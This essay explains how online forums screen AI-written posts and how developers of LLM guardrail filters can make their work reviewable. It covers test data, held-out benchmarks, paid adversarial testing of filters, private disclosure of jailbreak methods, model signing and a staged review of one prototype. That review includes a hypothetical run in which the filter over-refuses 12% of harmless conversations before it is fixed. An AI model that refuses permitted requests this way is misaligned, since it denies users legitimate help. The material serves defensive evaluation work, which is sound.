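LessWrong's moderators announced their current rules on "LLM output" in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* in 2026. The term covers text that a language model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially edited. Authors must put all of it in marked blocks that show which model produced it. The term doesn't cover code, text that a model only lightly edited, or a person's own writing about facts or arguments that a model helped to find. An established user may therefore have an AI agent write a whole filter and its tests, but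 must either write the description personally or mark it as LLM output.

A detector scores each post, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators used to enforce their rules fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established users. They now apply automatic rejection to established users too, and have lowered the threshold. The rules are strictest for newcomers. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bans all AI text from a first submission, and the moderators warn that a newcomer's post made up mostly of marked blocks will probably be rejected.

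The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. An author should be able to explain, if asked, why they are so sure of a sentence, but people sometimes find that they don't believe a sentence a model wrote for them. When a model smooths a paragraph about safety, it can easily turn "blocked the attacks we tried" into "blocks attacks", and the developer may not notice.

Some established users objected. One researcher, who dictates drafts, has a model rewrite them and then edits the result, thought the rules would force an AI label onto several popular posts. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them at zero. The researcher proposed letting authors declare that they stand by every word. A moderator rejected this because people, including some with a good reputation on the site, are bad at judging whether they do. Another user's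 experience supports the moderator. This user had defended cleaned-up dictation in the same discussion but later found the resulting drafts basically useless for other readers and rewrote them by hand.

The objectors still have a point that the policy is unclear. It doesn't define "substantially" edited, and the moderators promise only that they will know it when they see it. A newcomer can't ask for an exception as easily as a well-known researcher can.

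The EA Forum labels posts that appear to be AI-written instead of rejecting them. Since 3 July 2026, a commercial detector called Pangram has scored each post, and the forum adds one of three labels ("Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written") or none. Authors can see the likely label while drafting and can dispute it with the moderators. The forum had previously asked authors to disclose AI use, but some wrote needless disclosures, and others claimed to have heavily edited posts that a model had plainly generated. Moderators can still make low-quality posts less visible, but readers decide whether to open a labelled post.

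### A post that LessWrong rejected for its wording

One example is synthetic-life-charter, a three-layer safety prototype. Its developer introduced it in a first post on LessWrong that linked to two papers, the code and the tests, and asked readers where this kind of design fails. The site automatically rejected the post, giving the reason "No LLM generated, assisted/co-written, or edited work." The rejection was correct under the rule for newcomers, because the post ends with the line "Co-authored with AI assistance".

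The decision to reject the post had nothing to do with the 73 tests, so a reader can learn almost nothing from it about whether the prototype works. On the EA Forum, the same post would probably have appeared with a label, but it might still have attracted no qualified reader.

A forum's detector is itself a kind of guardrail, with a recall and a false positive rate, and an invented example shows what it gains and loses. Suppose 1,000 newcomers submit posts about safety layers. Models wrote 900 of the posts, of which 27 are sound, and people wrote the other 100, of which 20 are sound. The detector rejects 95% of the AI-written posts and 1% of the others:

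| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts to read | 1,000 | 144 |
| Sound posts among them | 47 | 21 |
| Reading time at 30 minutes each | 500 hours | 72 hours |

The moderators save 428 hours, and about one in seven of the posts they read is sound, up from one in 21. But the detector removes 26 of the 47 sound posts, nearly all because a model wrote them. A more accurate detector would still remove the model-written ones, because it checks who wrote a post, not whether the post is right.

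Volunteers with 72 hours still do better with the detector. Without it, they could read only 144 of the 1,000 posts, chosen at random, and would find about seven sound ones. Nobody has published a count, but LessWrong moderators describe receiving many weak AI-written submissions from new users every day, which suggests that the true proportions may be similar. The loss most affects people who write English poorly. LessWrong advises them to write in their own language and have a model translate word for word, which usually doesn't set off the detector.

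### Advice for people who think they have made a breakthrough

In 2025 a LessWrong user wrote a guide for people who believe that they have made a scientific discovery with a model's help. It warns that far more people have fooled themselves this way than have made real discoveries, and recommends three steps:

1. Give the work to a different leading model with no memory of earlier conversations, present it as someone else's, and decide beforehand how much weight its answer will get.
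2. State a specific hypothesis that an experiment could refute, record the prediction publicly, and then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest clear version, link to the raw data and analysis, and ask politely for feedback.

Several respondents argued that the second step defines science too narrowly, because observation and better explanations of known results also count. The guide's writer largely agreed but worried that people who had fooled themselves would use any exception as an excuse. The objection matters less for guardrails, since a claim that a filter blocks attacks is easy to test. The developer could predict that the filter will catch at least 80% of a collection of attacks that weren't used to develop it and block at most 2% of harmless prompts.

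The first step, asking a language model to judge the work, is less dependable. One commenter tried it on a self-described "crank-flavored" essay about ageing. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay as masterful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty. Newer models may judge better, but a developer who asks several and keeps the most favorable answer will learn nothing about the work's quality. A model is more useful for finding a particular fault that the developer can confirm, such as an error path that lets prompts through.

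Another reader described recognising their own project in the guide's list of warning signs, feeling humiliated, and carrying on with a sense of dread. Experts did not answer the reader's messages, so the reader decided to aim for peer review, where someone would have to evaluate the idea. A developer with a good filter can end up in the same position, because an expert can't tell from an email which of a hundred similar projects is worth an evening of review.

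### What a reviewable submission contains

Developers can improve their chances by making the work cheap to check. A submission that a stranger can review without writing to the developer has eight parts:

| Part | What to include | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who may attack, and what they can see and change | Ignore attacks the filter was never meant to stop |
| Claim | Error rates for a stated use | Decide which result would refute it |
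| Code | The filter, the test program and installation steps | Run both and read the error handling |
| Fixed versions | Release numbers and exact model, template and settings files | Test the same system |
| Test data | Every prompt, its label, its source and whether it influenced tuning | Look for leaks and near-copies |
| Raw results | The verdict, score and time for each prompt | Recalculate the rates |
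| Known failures | Missed attacks and false alarms, grouped by type | Spend time on new problems |
| Contact | A private address and a usual reply time | Report a flaw without publishing it |

Raw results need only one line per prompt, such as `p-017, harmless, blocked, 0.81, 94 ms`. A reviewer can use such a file, but not a summary such as "94% accuracy", to find all the false alarms and work out what a different threshold would have done. This harmless prompt, which scored 0.81, would have passed at a threshold of 0.85.

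Developers leave out known failures more often than any other information, perhaps because they fear that a list of faults will put readers off. Such a list is a good sign to a reviewer because it shows that someone looked for faults. For example, llmshieldr's public list of cases includes its mistakes.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The study covers models, not the filters around them, but it suggests that a hobby project with complete records would compare well with much larger projects.

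### Who does the checking, and what each method can detect

| Method | Who does the work | Who usually pays | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | A stranger with a suitable computer | Nobody | Missing files, scoring mistakes, results that depend on one machine |
| Shared held-out test | An organisation that keeps the data secret | A funder or the entrants | Tuning to familiar attacks |
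| Paid adversarial testing | Hired testers or bounty hunters | The developer or a sponsor | Weaknesses that an adapting attacker would find |
| Private reporting | Anyone who finds a flaw, then the developer | Nobody | Faults that appear in real use |
| Signed files | The developer, then each user | Costs almost nothing | Files that someone has changed or swapped |

Replication starts with running the same code on the same data. The reviewer should compare verdicts prompt by prompt, because two runs that each catch 90 of 100 attacks could still disagree about 20 of them. A filter made of fixed rules should give identical results, so any mismatch means that something in the set-up differs. A rerun can also expose mistakes in the published instructions. For example, IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models tell users to install version 1.0.1 of a tool, but the command that follows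 installs version 1.1.1.

A successful rerun of the developer's tests confirms that the developer reported the results honestly and completely, but it can't reveal weaknesses in the tests themselves. An outside reviewer who has the filter running should therefore spend another hour trying new prompts, including ordinary ones from daily use.

**Shared held-out tests** address that weakness. One organisation collects prompts, keeps them secret and runs every filter on them. This is easier for local guardrails than for hosted services, because the organisation can run the filter offline on its own machine, so the developer never receives the prompts. The organisation should limit how often each developer can submit a filter, since repeated submissions would let them tune it to the prompts.

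The test data also have to stay secret. ROOST reports that the games company Roblox has published a benchmark of synthetic group chats, with common evasion tricks, for testing filters that detect requests for personal information. Developers who have no data can now compare their filters, but anyone can also train on the chats, which would spoil them as a held-out test.

Results from **paid adversarial testing** are harder to interpret for a local filter than for a hosted one. Anthropic could log its testers' queries, but people who test a local filter do so on their own computers, and under an ordinary bounty they report only successes. If nobody claims a €500 reward within a month, the developer can't tell whether testers spent 300 hours on the filter or three. Paying two testers for ten hours each and requiring them to log every attempt costs more, but readers can interpret the result.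 The developer can add a bounty afterward, since it costs nothing until someone succeeds.

**Private reporting** lets a developer fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. In ordinary software security, the person who finds a flaw reports it to the developer, who confirms it and prepares a fix. Both publish the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. The deadline protects users from a developer who would rather ignore the problem.

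This routine needs some changes for guardrails. Every filter misses some prompts, so a single missed attack can usually go into the public list of failures. A private report makes sense for a method that works on many harmful requests, or for a software fault that turns the check off. The same method may defeat several guards, especially if their developers trained them from one base model. The finder should then tell all the developers before any of them publishes. A volunteer may not be able to coordinate this, and no single organization is required to.

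Reports also take time to read, so a developer who receives ten AI-written reports of imaginary flaws may miss a report of a real one. A good report includes the version tested, the number of attempts and successes, and enough detail to repeat the result.

### What a signed file proves

A review applies to one version, and users need to know whether they have that version. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard format for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

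1. The signing program computes a *hash* of each file. A hash is a fixed-length number that acts as a fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file changes it.
2. The program lists all the files with their hashes.
3. It signs the whole list with a private key that only the developer holds, and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. A user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

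The signed list can cover settings and test data as well as weights. This is useful for guardrails because their results also depend on the threshold and template. A developer without a key can sign by logging in. To check the signature in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the identity that should have signed the files, such as an email address, and the service that confirms it. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign each version of the models it publishes.

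The user has to know in advance who should have signed the guard, because an attacker can modify it and validly sign it under another name. A valid signature is also no evidence of quality, since a developer can sign a filter that misses every attack. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature too, so users need a separate notice to learn that they should stop using it.

Quantisation is the most common difficulty for local operators. Converting a guard's weights from 16 bits to 4 changes the file and its hash, so the original signature doesn't cover the smaller copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but users then have to trust that person, and the published error rates were measured on the original.

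Reviewers can also use hashes. If a test report lists the hash of every file the reviewer ran, users can check whether it applies to their own copy.

### The ROOST Model Community

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Later that year, alongside the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, it opened a community for people who build or use open guard models (ROOST, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*). Anyone can join, and members meet online for half an hour every two weeks and share evaluations and practical advice on GitHub.

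The community is mainly for people who protect online platforms, including individuals who host small social networks. ROOST says a model must be free to download, run on any platform and be trained specifically for safety work to become an official partner. It also prefers licences that allow commercial use. Developers whose models don't qualify can still attend the meetings. The developer of a small classifier could get advice there from people who run such models every day, which is hard to find on a general forum.

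Community feedback has already led to public changes in Roblox's Sentinel, which looks for signs of grooming across many chat messages and is unrelated to the proxy Sentinel Protocol. Sentinel originally suited Roblox's own systems best. Version 2.0 added a test program that other teams can run on their own labelled data, and Sentinel now shows reviewers why it selected a case. Members also share "policy packs", ready-written policies for guards that read the operator's rules.

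Guards that apply an operator's written policy are difficult to review. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a guard can score well because its built-in judgement happens to match the policy, then fail when an operator's rules differ. ROOST's own tests of Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral, found that it followed detailed policies better than short ones. To check whether a guard follows the policy it is given, a reviewer can have it judge the same texts under two opposite policies, one that bans fictional violence and one that allows it. If its verdicts stay the same, the guard is relying on its training instead.

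Partnership with ROOST is not independent certification, because ROOST promotes its partners' models and its founders include OpenAI and Roblox, whose models are in the community. ROOST also helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard before release. In November 2026 ROOST announced a study that is closer to outside review. It will measure how accurately tools detect child sexual abuse material and produce a guide to evaluating them. Independent developers generally can't lawfully hold such material, so they depend on an authorised organisation to run the tests.

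### What to withhold

A complete submission includes the attacks that got through, and attackers can read it too. What to publish depends on how much harm the attack could do, whether a fix exists, how many other systems share the flaw, and how easily someone else would find it. Withholding an attack that is already in a public collection protects nobody. But if a new method works on several guards and draws out dangerous instructions, its finder should keep the working details private at least until the developers have had time to respond.

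The public report can still give the affected versions, the type of harm, the number of attempts and successes, and what operators should do in the meantime, such as switching off a feature. Some operators will run the old version for years, so they need this information, and some details remain unsafe to publish even after a 90-day disclosure period ends. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, the working prompts may have to stay with a few trusted reviewers permanently.

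Withholding the test prompts makes it harder to check the developer's honesty, since the developer could change them after seeing the results. To make such a change detectable, the developer adds a long random string to the file of prompts before the test and publishes the file's hash. A reviewer who later receives the file in confidence can compute the hash and confirm that the prompts are the original ones. The random string keeps outsiders from checking guesses at short prompts against the hash.

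### One prototype in a staged review

Reviewers can save time by doing the cheapest checks first and stopping when one fails. Suppose 100 developers submit filters, and most of the filters drop out along the way:

| Stage | Filters checked | Hours per filter | Total hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read the claim and the evidence | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Rerun the developer's tests | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Test on new data | 10 | 10 | 100 |
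| Attack with knowledge of the filter | 3 | 20 | 60 |

The numbers are invented, but the saving is typical of any such sequence. The reviewers spend 330 hours, whereas putting all 100 filters through every stage would take 3,450. The first stage can also replace a style detector, and it is less likely to reject sound work because it screens for missing evidence. However, it is slower than a style detector, and a model can fill in a form with made-up figures, so the second stage has to follow soon after.

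As it stands, synthetic-life-charter would not get past reading, the first stage of review, because it comes without error rates. The reviewer would ask the developer for a claim such as "Against users who can only type, at most 10% of harmful conversations end in an unsafe answer, and the system refuses at most 2% of harmless ones." The developer would also have to define "system integrity", which, according to the post, no pair of layers could maintain.

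The reviewer downloads version 3.3.0, the release that accompanies the developer's paper on the stress tests, and reruns all 73 tests. The reviewer then runs them on a trivial program that refuses every message and so, like the prototype, never becomes more permissive under pressure. If this program passes most of the tests, the tests can't distinguish a good safety layer from a useless one, and the developer needs better tests before anyone spends more time on the review.

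Suppose the tests hold up, and someone other than the developer then collects new data: 300 harmless and 200 harmful conversations. All are long, because the design is meant to become stricter over several messages. The harmless set includes frustrated users who repeat themselves, since insistence alone might push the system towards refusal. In this imagined run, 60 of the harmful conversations succeed against the model alone and 14 succeed against the model with the prototype, which is within the claim. But the prototype also refuses 36 of the harmless ones, or 12%, which is six times the claimed limit.

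The developer lowers the weight the risk score gives to repetition and releases a new version. The reviewer tests it on 300 different harmless conversations, because the first set has now influenced the design, and reruns the harmful ones to check that protection hasn't dropped. This time the prototype refuses 5 of the 300, or 1.7%. That agrees with the claim, though a sample of this size can't rule out a true rate of nearly 4%.

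Two paid testers attack the safety layer. Each gets the code and ten hours, and logs every attempt. One finds a method that works repeatedly and reports it privately. The developer repairs the fault, and both testers try again because the repair may have opened another gap. The public report includes the kind of weakness and the number of attempts, but not the method.

**Release.** The developer signs the final code, settings and model files together. The reviewer publishes the two error rates with their uncertainty, the known failures and the file hashes. The developer can then write a new LessWrong post by hand and link to these. An operator who downloads the prototype can check its files against the hashes. An operator who later edits a pattern or swaps the model will have to repeat at least the second and third stages.
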